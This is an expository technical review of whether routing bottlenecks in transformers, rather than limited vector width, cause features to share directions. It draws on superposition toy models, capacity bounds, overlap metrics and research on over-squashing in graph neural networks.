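# Information routing bottlenecks as a cause of feature crowding in transformers

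## The question and the concepts it needs

Feature crowding occurs when several of the properties, or features, that a neural network represents share directions in its internal vectors, so that reading off one also picks up part of another. The usual explanation is that there are more features to represent than the vectors have dimensions, so some have to share. A less familiar explanation is a bottleneck in how information moves through the network. In a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, information from thousands of words has to pass through a limited number of components before it reaches the place where the model produces its next word. This bottleneck could cause features to share directions even when the vectors have enough dimensions to keep them separate.

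The difference matters to interpretability researchers, who study a network's internal numbers to work out what it computes. Comparing the two explanations requires knowing how a transformer moves information and what a "feature" is.

### How a transformer moves information

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). It keeps one vector for each token position and updates it at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself. Each layer reads from it by taking a linear projection, computes something, and writes to it by adding the result back. Because layers only add, whatever one layer writes stays in the stream until another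 cancels it. The vector's width, or number of dimensions, ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

Transformers have two main kinds of component. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the vector at each position separately. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so they are an obvious place to look for a bottleneck. A head first projects the vector xⱼ at every position j down to a short value vector, vⱼ = W_V xⱼ. It then forms a weighted average for the receiving position i, rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, and adds W_O rᵢ to the residual stream at that position. The head computes the weights Aᵢⱼ by comparing a query, projected from the vector at the receiving position, with a key, projected from the vector at the source position. A closer match gives a larger weight, and the softmax function makes all the weights positive and makes them sum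 to one.

This arithmetic limits a head in two ways. First, its value vectors are short, often 64 or 128 dimensions, so its contribution to a position lies in a subspace of that size however many tokens it draws on. Second, the head uses the same weights for everything it moves. Suppose position 9 needs the grammatical number of token 3 and the tense of token 7. A head that carries both properties and splits its weight evenly between the two tokens delivers half of each property from each token, and nothing at position 9 shows which token each half came from. Two heads, one per token, would avoid this mixture.

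Standard language models also use a causal mask, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Lee (2025) explains in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* that the model is trained to predict each next token, and seeing later tokens would give the answer away. The mask turns the tokens into a directed graph in which the first token can influence every other position but receives nothing from them, while the last can receive from all. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) point out in *Transformers need glasses!* that the prediction of the next token usually depends on the last token's final vector alone. Whatever a text of ten thousand tokens contributes to the next word must therefore be in that one vector when the prediction is made. The vector doesn't need to hold the whole text, because the heads can select and most of a long text has no bearing on any particular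 next word. How much it must hold at once is an empirical question.

### Features, and the width explanation

Researchers commonly picture a feature as a direction in the space of these vectors. If feature i has direction wᵢ and is present with strength fᵢ, the vector is the sum h = Σ fᵢwᵢ, and projecting h onto wᵢ gives an estimate of fᵢ. For example, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reports a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of the field, lists representations that fit this picture badly and treats it as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

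If all the directions are perpendicular, each projection returns only its own feature. But a space of n dimensions has room for only n perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied what a network does when it has more features than dimensions. They trained networks small enough to inspect completely. The input is a list x of artificial features, each of which is zero with some fixed probability (the sparsity) and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions, h = Wx, and then tries to restore it, x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). The columns of W are the feature directions, b is a set of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by feature importance.

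When a network has two dimensions for five features, the number it represents depends on how sparse the features are. When they are dense, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80 per cent of the time, it keeps four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it keeps all five, arranged as a pentagon. This use of overlapping directions to represent more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

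Representing more features than there are dimensions causes interference. In a regular pentagon of unit vectors, neighbouring directions have a cosine of about 0.31, so when only one feature is active, at strength 1, its projection onto each neighbour is about 0.31 instead of zero. Its projections onto the two far directions are about −0.81. ReLU removes the negative values without changing the active feature's value. A slightly negative offset b can remove the small positive ones, though it also shrinks the true values somewhat. Elhage and colleagues show that a purely linear network, which has no ReLU, never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions.

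Sparsity makes the interference from superposition worth accepting, because features that are rarely active rarely collide. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the smallest case, in which two on/off features share a single dimension, with h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is on. The code fails only when both are on, because they cancel. If each is on 5 per cent of the time, independently, that happens once in 400 inputs, and a ReLU decoder recovers about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder recovers half, however rare the features are.

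High-dimensional spaces have far more room than these examples suggest, since the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Still, there is good reason to expect real transformers to run short of room. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues (2021) calculate that halfway through a 50-layer model, 100 neurons per dimension could already have written to the stream.

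However, superposition in large language models remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues state. Much of the evidence for it is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons can have other causes, and Bereska and Gavves (2024) give two in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*. Feature directions may be perpendicular to one another but not aligned with the neurons, or noise in training may spread one feature redundantly over several neurons. In the first case, if two perpendicular feature directions are rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, although the features do not overlap.

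The other main line of evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's vectors into a large dictionary of directions. Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary had about 34 million entries, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The toy model requires this sort of sparsity. However, the researchers chose the dictionary's size, and roughly 65 per cent of its entries were never active over ten million tokens. Barez and colleagues say that such methods can also return interpretable features where there is no superposition. Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks" from their own toy models.

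### The routing explanation

In the toy model the features simply arrive. All of them are present in the input at once, and the only question is how to fit them into h. A transformer has to bring them together first, from different positions and through heads of limited size, and the rival explanation of crowding starts there. It is a causal chain with three steps:

1. Routing is constricted somewhere: information from many sources has to pass through few paths, heads or positions.
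2. Because of the constriction, some vector carries more information than it otherwise would, or carries it in a different mixture.
3. Features in that vector share directions that they would not otherwise share.

The idea comes from research on graph neural networks, in which each node updates its vector by combining messages from its neighbours. A transformer layer does much the same, with tokens as the nodes and attention weights as the connections. Graph researchers have studied bottlenecks for years under the name "over-squashing", the loss or compression of information as it passes through a graph. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025) connect bottlenecks to features in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*. They write that message passing keeps mixing the features of many neighbours into vectors of fixed width, and that the resulting "capacity pressure" encourages features to share channels.

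This account is plausible, but each step can happen without leading to the next. A constriction can block information instead of overloading the vector behind it, and a vector that receives less has less to crowd. A fuller vector need not be crowded either, as long as perpendicular directions remain free. The third step also contains a comparison, in the words "would not otherwise". To establish it, an experimenter would have to change the routing while holding the width and the set of features fixed, and then see the overlap change. Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next, and much of what researchers have proved or measured bears only on the first.

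### Too many features in one place, or overlap with room to spare

The phrase "crowding despite ample width" can mean two things. In a small example, a model has 16-dimensional vectors and tracks four features of every token: whether it is a noun, is plural, is in French, and is inside quotation marks. Four perpendicular directions fit easily, with twelve dimensions left over, so the width is ample for representing the features of any one token.

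Now suppose that the routes through the network force the last position to hold all four facts about each of five earlier tokens, and to keep track of which fact belongs to which token. Some of these 20 features must overlap, because the position has only 16 dimensions. On this reading, routing increases the number of features at one position until the width is no longer enough. The width explanation still holds for that position, but routing explains why so many features had to be there, when the same model could have left the facts where they were and fetched them as needed. Pertl and colleagues describe this kind of capacity pressure.

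On the other, bolder reading, two of the directions lie close together even though the position holds only four features and has twelve dimensions free. They might be 26 degrees apart, for example, which is a cosine of 0.9. The geometry doesn't require them to be this close. If routing is responsible, the cause must be how the information was mixed on its way to the position, not how much of it there is.

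Something similar happens in practice. Pertl and colleagues trained graph networks with 16 channels per node on a task that involves four shapes (rings of three, four, five and six nodes). For two of their three architectures, most runs ended with at least one pair of shapes whose node-level directions had an absolute cosine above 0.9. They conclude that the overlap is not merely a symptom of too little capacity. This is strong evidence that features can crowd even when there are fewer of them than channels, but much weaker evidence that a bottleneck causes the crowding, because rings of similar size already have a lot in common and the paper leaves the link to over-squashing for future work.

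Overlap of this second kind interferes with reading features but does not make them unrecoverable. If two features have a cosine similarity of 0.9 and only the second is active, a plain projection onto the first still gives 0.9 times the second's strength. A later layer can separate the two exactly by reading along a direction perpendicular to the unwanted feature. To register the wanted feature at full strength, that readout vector has to be about 2.3 times as long as the one used for plain projection, which amplifies any noise by the same factor. With 20 features in 16 dimensions, no set of linear readouts can separate all of them exactly, so recovery has to rely on sparsity.

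The word "superposition" can hide this difference because researchers define it differently. For Elhage and colleagues, it means more features than dimensions, so four features in 16 dimensions would not count unless their directions were linearly dependent. Pertl and colleagues use the word for any sharing of directions. Shi and colleagues require that the directions overlap and that a decoder can still recover every feature to a specified accuracy, and they note that fewer features than dimensions can meet both conditions. "Feature crowding" is the safer term when the number of features is unknown, as it nearly always is in a trained language model.

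### Three things that can be "similar"

A second source of confusion is the word "similar", which the literature on transformers uses for at least three different comparisons. Crowding concerns the angle between two feature directions in the same space. Over-smoothing concerns tokens, whose vectors at different positions of the same input grow more alike as successive layers mix them. Lee compares this to dollops of paint that first swirl together and then become a single colour. Representational collapse concerns whole inputs. Barbero and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a long sequence and the same sequence with its last token repeated produce arbitrarily close vectors at the last position. Once the difference is smaller than the hardware's rounding error, the model cannot respond differently to the two sequences.

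The 16-dimensional example shows that each of these can occur without the others. If every token in a passage is a French plural noun in quotation marks, and the vectors encode nothing else, the vectors are all identical, even though the four feature directions may be perpendicular. If two long texts differ in a single fact, and that fact reaches the last position only very weakly, the two final vectors nearly coincide. Here too the directions can be perpendicular, since only the vector's extent along one of them has changed. Conversely, two features can lie 26 degrees apart in a model whose vectors for different tokens and different inputs are all easy to distinguish.

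There is one exception, which the literature tends to obscure by using "rank collapse" in two senses. Lee treats it as another name for over-smoothing, while *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* (2026) uses it only for vectors that collapse into a low-dimensional subspace. Rank collapse in this stricter sense is relevant to crowding. If a layer's vectors occupy only three of 16 dimensions, four features have to share those three, even though the layer is nominally 16 wide. Whether it is harmful for vectors to grow alike is a separate question. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) argues that it is neither always good nor always bad, since some collapsed arrangements suit the task.

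Lee also equates over-squashing with representational collapse. Over-squashing describes what happens to information as it moves through the model. Representational collapse is a related but different concept, which describes where the representations of two particular inputs end up. A proof that last-token vectors converge does not by itself establish anything about the angles between features.

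### Why the cause matters

If crowding comes from a shortage of dimensions, it can in principle be relieved by representing fewer features or by widening the vectors, which takes more compute. If it comes from routing, extra width may not help. On the bolder reading, the vectors already have free dimensions, and adding more does not make training any more likely to use them. On the milder reading, extra width relieves the crowded position, but only until more sources feed into it. In the example above, 20 dimensions are enough for five tokens, but a hundred tokens would need 400. Where the bottleneck is the attention head, widening the residual stream does not widen the head. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) observes that capacity calculations for superposition have mostly dealt with MLPs. Attention heads have their own limits, including in the key and query projections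 that set their attention weights.

The cause of crowding also affects how researchers interpret a model. Sparse autoencoders suit features that are numerous and rarely active at the same time, which is what the width explanation predicts. Features that overlap because they passed through the same head together may well be active together, which makes them harder for a method that relies on sparsity to tell apart. Barez and colleagues describe work that tries to prevent crowding by design, mainly by constraining weights and activations. If routing turns out to be an important cause, some of that work would have to address the connections between tokens: how many heads there are, what each can carry, and which positions can reach which others.

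## How much width is enough, and what else makes features overlap

Whether features crowd "despite ample width" depends on how much width is ample, which varies with how many features a position holds, how many are active at once, and how later layers read them. Below, d is the width, m is the number of features, and k is the number active on a single input.

### Thresholds for ample width

The simplest threshold is m = d, because every feature can have its own perpendicular direction until m exceeds d. Here m includes only the features that the model represents, which may be fewer than the data contain. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) estimates m from the lengths of the direction vectors, because a feature that the model has dropped has a vector of almost zero length.

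Beyond the threshold, the Welch bound limits how small the overlap can be. For m directions of unit length in d dimensions, Shi and colleagues give it as follows. At least one pair must have a cosine, ignoring its sign, of

√((m − d) / (d(m − 1))) or more.

For the earlier example of 20 features in 16 dimensions, the bound is about 0.11, which corresponds to an angle of 83 degrees. Adding features raises the bound toward a limit of 1/√d, which is 0.25 for 16 dimensions and 0.016 for 4,096.

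Small overlaps can still add up when many features are active together. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) ask how wide a layer must be for linear probes to read every feature with an error below ε. A linear probe here is a fixed vector that a later layer projects onto. The probes must work on every input with at most k active features, each with a strength between −1 and 1.

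Their construction chooses the feature directions at random and reads each feature along its own direction. If every cosine is below ε/k, then k active features can disturb a reading by less than ε in total. Random directions satisfy this condition with probability at least 1 − δ when

d = (2k²/ε²)(2 ln m − ln δ).

The required width therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, but with the square of the number active at once. By the same calculation, a million random directions fit into 4,096 dimensions with every cosine below about 0.13, so a pair of features with a cosine of 0.9 in such a space needs an explanation other than lack of room.

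Garg and colleagues also prove that no choice of directions and linear probes does much better. The width d must be at least of order (k²/log k) · log(m/k). The proof uses a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature, which has rank at most d. A low-rank table whose diagonal entries are close to one must have a sizeable entry off the diagonal, and the same is true of every large enough part of the table. Interfering pairs are then so common that some probe responds noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so an input that activates k of these features and no others pushes the probe's reading off by more than ε. Adding a bias and an activation function such as ReLU to the probe does not significantly change the result.

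That worst input may never occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asks only that the readout work with high probability for a given combination of active features when the directions are random. Much of the interference then cancels, and without noise a width of

d = (2k/ε²) ln(2m/δ)

is enough. This grows with k instead of k². A nonlinear decoder can also achieve linear growth while covering every combination. Classical results in compressed sensing, which Garg and colleagues review, show that a decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with a vector needs a width of order k log(m/k).

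Suppose a model represents a million on/off features. An error below 0.5 is enough to tell whether each is present, so ε = 0.5, and let δ = 0.01. The formulas then give these widths:

| Readout | Ten features active | Twenty features active |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, for every input (Garg and colleagues) | 25,800 | 103,200 |
| Linear, for a typical input (Vompa) | 1,530 | 3,060 |
| Nonlinear, for every input (compressed sensing) | 115 × a constant | 216 × a constant |

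By the same formulas, 4,096 dimensions are enough for three active features on every input, or for 26 on a typical input. This gives a more precise version of the milder reading of the routing explanation, in which attention heads can overload a position just by increasing the number of active features there (k), even if the model has no more features overall.

These widths are for storing features, and computing with the stored features can require more width. Shi and colleagues report Adler and Shavit's (2024) result that, for certain families of logical tasks, a network of width d can compute at most about d²/log d outputs, whereas the number of on/off features it can store grows exponentially with d.

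Linear readouts can separate many nearly parallel features, as they did two in the earlier example. Garg and colleagues show this by adding one shared vector to every feature direction and a different shared vector, almost perpendicular to the first, to every probe. The directions become nearly parallel, but the shared vectors hardly affect the readings, so the probes still recover every feature. This requires longer vectors, as with two features, and also a wider layer. For cosines of about 0.9, the shared vector is three times as long as the part that distinguishes each feature, and the width in their guarantee increases by a factor of about 256. If all the directions and probes must have a length close to one, this arrangement is impossible and the features have to be nearly perpendicular.

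### How researchers measure overlap

When researchers know which features to look for, they can estimate a direction for each and compare the directions. Pertl and colleagues do this in two ways, by averaging the vectors of inputs in the same class and by training linear probes. They put the m directions into the rows of a matrix and calculate its singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on, which measure how far the rows extend along a set of perpendicular axes. The effective rank estimates how many of these axes the features really use:

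EffRank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ.

The Superposition Index, SI = m / EffRank, is the number of features m divided by the effective rank, which gives the number of features per effective axis. A value of 1 means that each feature has an axis to itself.

Their third measure, Welch-normalised overlap (WNO), considers the angles. Let c be the average squared cosine over all pairs of features, and let r be the effective rank rounded up. Random directions in r dimensions would have an average of 1/r, and the Welch bound gives the smallest possible average, w = max(0, (m − r)/(r(m − 1))). Then

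WNO = 1 − (1/r − c) / (1/r − w).

A WNO of 0 means the average overlap is as low as geometry allows, 1 means it equals that of random directions, and anything above 1 means it is higher than that.

For example, suppose four features in 16 dimensions form two perpendicular pairs, with a cosine of 0.9 within each pair. The effective rank is about 3.2 and the Superposition Index is 1.24, which suggests only mild sharing even though each feature nearly coincides with another. The average squared cosine is 0.27, so the WNO is 1.08, slightly worse than random. This WNO uses r = 4, the number of dimensions the features occupy; with all 16 dimensions, it would be 4.3. Pertl and colleagues prefer r = 4 because a layer may use only part of its width. The drawback for the present question is that this leaves out the unused dimensions that make the overlap surprising.

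Averages can also hide complete overlap. Six directions in a plane can form a regular hexagon, or three can lie on each of two perpendicular axes. Both arrangements have an effective rank of 2, a Superposition Index of 3 and a WNO of 0, but in the second, no decoder can tell apart the three features that share an axis. The individual cosines would show this overlap, so studies of crowding should report them alongside any summary measure.

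A per-feature measure helps show whether the width forced an overlap. Shi and colleagues define the capacity of feature i, with direction wᵢ, as Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩². It is 1 for a feature perpendicular to all the others and 2/5 for each feature in a pentagon, and the capacities sum to at most d. In the four-feature example they sum to about 2.2, well below both the number of features and the width, so there was room to spread the directions further. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, object that pairwise comparisons give little idea of how features are organised as a whole. Their example is a model that represents rock, paper and scissors in one plane, and heads and tails on a separate axis. They propose identifying such groups from the eigenvalues and eigenspaces of WWᵀ, where the columns of W are the feature directions.

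All these measures depend on how researchers obtained the directions. A linear probe finds a direction for reading a feature, which can differ from the direction along which the model writes it, as Garg and colleagues' construction shows. Pertl and colleagues' node-level directions come from probes, so a cosine of 0.9 between two of them does not directly measure the angle between the directions along which the model writes those features.

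In a trained language model, the features themselves are usually unknown. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, therefore estimate how many there are from a sparse autoencoder. For each entry in its dictionary, they add up the activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all entries. This gives the entry's share pᵢ. The number of effective features is then

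F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), and the measure of superposition is ψ = F/d.

F is 5 when five dictionary entries have equal shares of the activation, and close to 1 when one entry accounts for nearly all of it. Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to carry its features without interference. On this view, superposition is lossy compression. When ψ is above 1, the layer has fewer neurons than it needs, so its features interfere.

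The measure had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values from the models' own weights in a test on 100 toy models, each of which passed 20 features through five neurons. In one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, about 21,000 dictionary entries were active, but F was only 5,600 because rarely used entries add little to it.

F ignores the angles between features. In the four-feature example it is at most 4, so ψ is no more than 0.25 in 16 dimensions, which would indicate no superposition. F can therefore miss crowding in which features overlap even though there are enough dimensions to keep them separate. It also depends on the autoencoder. With a weak sparsity penalty, F kept growing as the dictionary grew, because the autoencoder split single features into several. The researchers recommend using F to compare networks measured in the same way, not as a literal count.

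Scores based on individual neurons may also count a response to a single word as a response to several unrelated concepts. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines neurons that a standard score marks as responding to several concepts, using a dataset of words with more than one meaning. About 57 per cent of the pairs of inputs that activated these neurons contained the same word form. Sparse autoencoders did not solve the problem, since between 18 and 32 per cent of the active features in each layer of GPT-2 failed to distinguish the senses of a word, and a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result.

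### Chance collisions in training

Features can also share a direction by accident. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024), in *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, call this incidental polysemanticity and show that it can happen even when there are enough neurons for every feature. Their model is a toy autoencoder similar to the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, but with at least as many neurons as features and a penalty on the total activation. The penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same rate, while the pressure to represent a feature increases each weight in proportion to its size. Large weights therefore grow and small ones disappear, until each feature relies on a single neuron, usually the one that started with the largest weight for that feature.

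In a layer of d neurons, two features have their largest starting weights on the same neuron with probability 1/d. If both weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and only the one with the larger weight stays on the neuron. If the signs are opposite, each feature pushes the other's output below zero, where ReLU removes the error, so both can stay. The expected number of shared neurons for m features is therefore about m²/4d. For 256 features, this predicts 64 shared neurons in a layer of 256, and still about four in a layer of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues' experiments over this range closely matched the prediction.

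This is a clear case of overlap with plenty of spare width, since the two features on a shared neuron have exactly opposite directions. But every training input contained only one active feature. Opposite features cancel when both are active, so training would favor separating them if they often occurred together in the data. The experiment does not establish how many collisions would remain in that case. The activation penalty also matters because it ties features to individual neurons, although Lecomte and colleagues find that noise in the neurons can also do this.

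Repeating the training from different random weights would help to separate chance collisions from routing effects. Chance collisions should involve different pairs of features each time and become rarer in proportion to the width. A routing effect should keep affecting features whose information travels by the same route, and it should weaken when an experimenter opens another route at the same width. In Pertl and colleagues' graph networks, triangles most often overlapped with squares, and pentagons with hexagons, over 250 training runs per architecture. Chance would not favour the same pairs so consistently, but similarity in shape or a shared route could.

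### Features that occur together

Correlations in the data also affect which features overlap. In Elhage and colleagues' toy models, correlated features took perpendicular directions when there was enough room. They took similar directions when there was less room, and merged when there was even less. Features that rarely occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

Overlap between correlated features can actually be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, give the example of "December" and "Christmas". If the two directions overlap, the presence of "December" increases the reading for "Christmas", which is often correct because the words tend to appear together. When an autoencoder reads feature i along its own direction, the result before any offset or ReLU is

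|wᵢ|²fᵢ + Σⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩fⱼ, where the sum runs over the other features.

For uncorrelated features, the sum is noise. But if the features vary together in no more than d independent ways, a linear network can choose directions for which the sum equals the missing part of the signal, (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ.

Prieto and colleagues first trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a circle, like those between the months of the year. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU autoencoder also arranged the feature directions in a circle. With six to ten, it used pairs of opposite directions. With 12, the directions became perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

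They then used text from Wikipedia. Each sample recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. In an autoencoder with 1,000 dimensions, the 12 months again formed a circle. No two of them were perpendicular, yet a linear decoder explained 98 per cent of their variance. The reconstruction of some words depended on interference from others. The autoencoder barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word in the input, but explained more than half of its variance in real samples. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81 per cent of the samples containing it. Vompa points out that familiar associations make the reconstruction worse for unusual combinations such as "Christmas in July".

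These results explain which features overlap better than they explain why features would overlap when there are enough dimensions to separate them. A thousand dimensions for 10,000 words is only one for every ten words, and in the smaller experiment the overlap vanished once there was a dimension for every feature. But a language model, unlike an autoencoder, doesn't have to reconstruct every feature separately, so training may put less pressure on it to separate correlated features even when it has enough dimensions to do so.

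Some features appear to overlap because researchers count them separately when the model represents them as values of a single quantity. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the direction from one American city to another. No city pair appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations between cities. The network still learned to represent each city by its coordinates. Accuracy was 98 per cent with the full vectors, 93 per cent with only the part that encoded the coordinates, and 22 per cent with that part removed. Neighbouring cities have similar vectors in such a network because their coordinates are similar, not because of routing or a shortage of dimensions.

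To tell correlation from routing, an experimenter could remove the correlations from the training data and leave the routing unchanged. If the overlap disappears, the data caused it. But routing can also create correlations. Prieto and colleagues' samples combine 20 lines or paragraphs, which brings together words that never share a sentence. An attention head that averages over 20 tokens similarly brings together information from those tokens at the receiving position. Routing may therefore cause overlap by creating correlations, rather than as a separate cause. The strongest sign of a routing effect would be overlap between features that are unrelated in the text but regularly reach the same position together, particularly if the overlap disappeared when they arrived separately.

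### Training that settles in few dimensions

Training may also leave part of the available width unused. One reason is weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Prieto and colleagues compare this sum for two arrangements of m features. If each feature has a direction of unit length, the sum is m. If the features instead share a d-dimensional subspace that captures their correlations, the sum is only d. For 10,000 words and 800 dimensions, the second sum is less than a tenth of the first. In the Wikipedia experiment, clusters of related words were clear at a width of 200 and faded at 800, but returned when the researchers added weight decay. The penalty made related words crowd more closely than the width alone required.

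Something similar can happen without such a penalty. In some of Pertl and colleagues' runs, the vectors for whole graphs occupied fewer dimensions than the number of features the network had learned, yet the network remained accurate.

A model can use few dimensions without its features overlapping, since its task may need only a few features. Bereska and colleagues studied small transformers that reversed or sorted sequences, including a reversal model built by hand with 45 dimensions. They measured only about 12 effective features for reversal and ten for sorting. When they compressed the models to fewer dimensions than that, the number of effective features fell with the number of dimensions, and eventually the models stopped working. Superposition did not rise above ψ = 1, probably because these tasks use most of their features on every input, leaving little of the sparsity that makes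 overlap tolerable.

If training has confined the vectors to too few dimensions, they should have a low effective rank throughout the layer, and changing the weight decay or the starting weights should relieve the crowding without any change in routing. The first token of a text is an imperfect control. It receives nothing from other positions, but all positions share the same weights, so a bottleneck at later positions could also influence the directions the model uses for the first token.

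### Adversarial training and spare capacity

Overlap depends on more than width. When Pertl and colleagues widened the last hidden layer of their graph networks, overlap fell, rose briefly around the point where the width matched the number of classes, and then fell again. If width alone determined overlap, widening a network should reduce it steadily, and two networks of the same width trained on the same task should overlap to a similar extent.

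Bereska and colleagues' experiments with adversarial training count against the second. Adversarial training includes training inputs with small changes designed to make a network give the wrong answer. Elhage and colleagues had suggested that interference between features makes networks vulnerable to such changes, which would mean that adversarial training should reduce superposition. Bereska and colleagues tested this prediction on image classifiers, varying the strength of the attacks, the number of classes and the size of the network.

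The result depended on how hard the task was relative to the network's capacity. When the networks had only two classes to distinguish, adversarial training increased the number of effective features, up to twice the original number. With ten classes the number usually fell, by as much as 60 per cent. Single-layer networks with eight hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper image network, adversarial training gave the later layers up to four times as many effective features, but not when the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its normal width. The researchers describe the two outcomes as a regime of abundance, in which networks add features that help them resist attacks, and a regime of scarcity, in which they discard features.

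Each comparison held the width fixed while the training changed, so ψ rose or fell with the number of effective features. Width therefore did not determine measured superposition. The experiments provide less evidence about geometric crowding, because ψ does not measure whether the features moved closer together. Some patterns remain unexplained, including cases where mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it.

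A test of the routing explanation would face the same complication. Removing an attention head or restricting which tokens a position can reach makes many tasks harder. A harder task may change how many features a network represents, even if the bottleneck does not make their directions overlap more. An experimenter would need to compare networks that perform equally well and measure the angles between the same features in each.

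## Over-squashing in graph networks: lost sensitivity and full storage

Graph neural networks are convenient for studying routing bottlenecks because experimenters can design the graph to suit each test. But the term over-squashing covers two problems. A signal may barely reach its destination, or a vector may have no room to store more information. Only the second problem leads directly to feature crowding.

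### Message passing and the growing neighbourhood

Each node in a graph network starts with a vector that describes it, such as the type of an atom in a molecule. The order of the neighbours' messages makes no difference, because each layer usually adds or averages them. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the simplest and most common types, the new vector of node v is

h′ᵥ = σ(W Σᵤ hᵤ / cᵤᵥ).

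The sum runs over v and its neighbours, W is a learned matrix that all nodes share, and σ is a nonlinear function such as ReLU. Unlike an attention head, a GCN cannot weight neighbours by the content of their messages, because cᵤᵥ depends only on how many neighbours u and v have.

Information moves one step per layer, so a node needs at least r layers to receive anything from a node r steps away. By then it also receives information from all the nearer nodes. In a graph where every node has k neighbours, Lee counts k sources after one layer, k² after two and kˡ after l. If k is four, a node can have up to 4,096 sources after six layers.

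Alon and Yahav (2020), in *On the Bottleneck of Graph Neural Networks and its Practical Implications*, pointed out that a node's vector stays the same size however much information it receives. They named this problem over-squashing and compared it with a weakness of early recurrent sequence models, which had to compress their whole input into one vector before producing any output. The amount of information to compress grows linearly with input length in those models, but it can grow exponentially with distance in a graph.

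To demonstrate the problem, they built a task on a binary tree. Each leaf has a label and an identifying number, the root has one of those numbers, and the network must output the label of the matching leaf. The pairing of numbers and labels changes from one example to the next, so the network has to bring information from all the leaves to the root. At depth four, with 16 leaves, a GCN reached only 70 per cent accuracy. At depth five, none of the four network types they tried reached 100 per cent. Both results are for training accuracy, so the networks failed to fit the data, not just to generalise.

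Alon and Yahav also calculated how wide the vector at the root must be. A tree of depth r has 2ʳ leaves, and the labels can be arranged on them in (2ʳ)!/2^(2ʳ − 1) ways that matter to the network. A vector of d numbers with 32 bits each can take 2^(32d) different values. It needs at least one for each arrangement, so

2^(32d) > (2ʳ)! / 2^(2ʳ − 1).

By this formula, 32 dimensions are enough for a depth of at most seven, and a depth of seven requires only 19. In practice, trained networks could not get beyond that depth even with 512 dimensions. The formula counts the bits that a vector could hold, but training by gradient descent may not produce a network that uses them all.

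### Lost sensitivity

In 2022, Jake Topping and colleagues turned from storage to a different quantity, the sensitivity of one node to another. This is the amount by which the final vector at node v changes when the input at a distant node u changes slightly. Di Giovanni, Giusti and colleagues (2023), in *On Over-Squashing in Message Passing Neural Networks*, proved a limit on it for networks of any width. After m layers,

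‖∂hᵥ⁽ᵐ⁾/∂hᵤ⁽⁰⁾‖ ≤ (c_σ w d)ᵐ · (Sᵐ)ᵥᵤ.

The left-hand side is the sensitivity, measured as the size of the matrix of partial derivatives. The first factor on the right depends on the model through c_σ, the steepest slope of the nonlinear function (1 for ReLU); w, the largest entry in any weight matrix; and d, the width. The second factor depends on the graph's topology, the pattern of its connections. In the matrix S = c_r I + c_a A, c_r scales what a node keeps of its own vector, represented by the identity matrix I, and c_a scales what it takes from its neighbours, represented by the matrix A of connection weights. The entry (Sᵐ)ᵥᵤ adds up the weights of all the m-step routes from u to v.

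The topology factor is easy to calculate for a ring. Suppose a source and a target are on opposite sides, r steps apart, in a GCN that takes no separate contribution from a node's own vector. Each connection has a weight of ½ and there are two routes, so the factor is 2 × (½)ʳ, or about 0.002 at ten steps. Di Giovanni and colleagues give formulas for two other graphs. At the same distance, the factor is about 0.026 for a ring with extra cross-links and 0.00014 for a fully connected cluster with a path attached. When they trained four types of network to carry a label from source to target, the task was harder on graphs with smaller factors.

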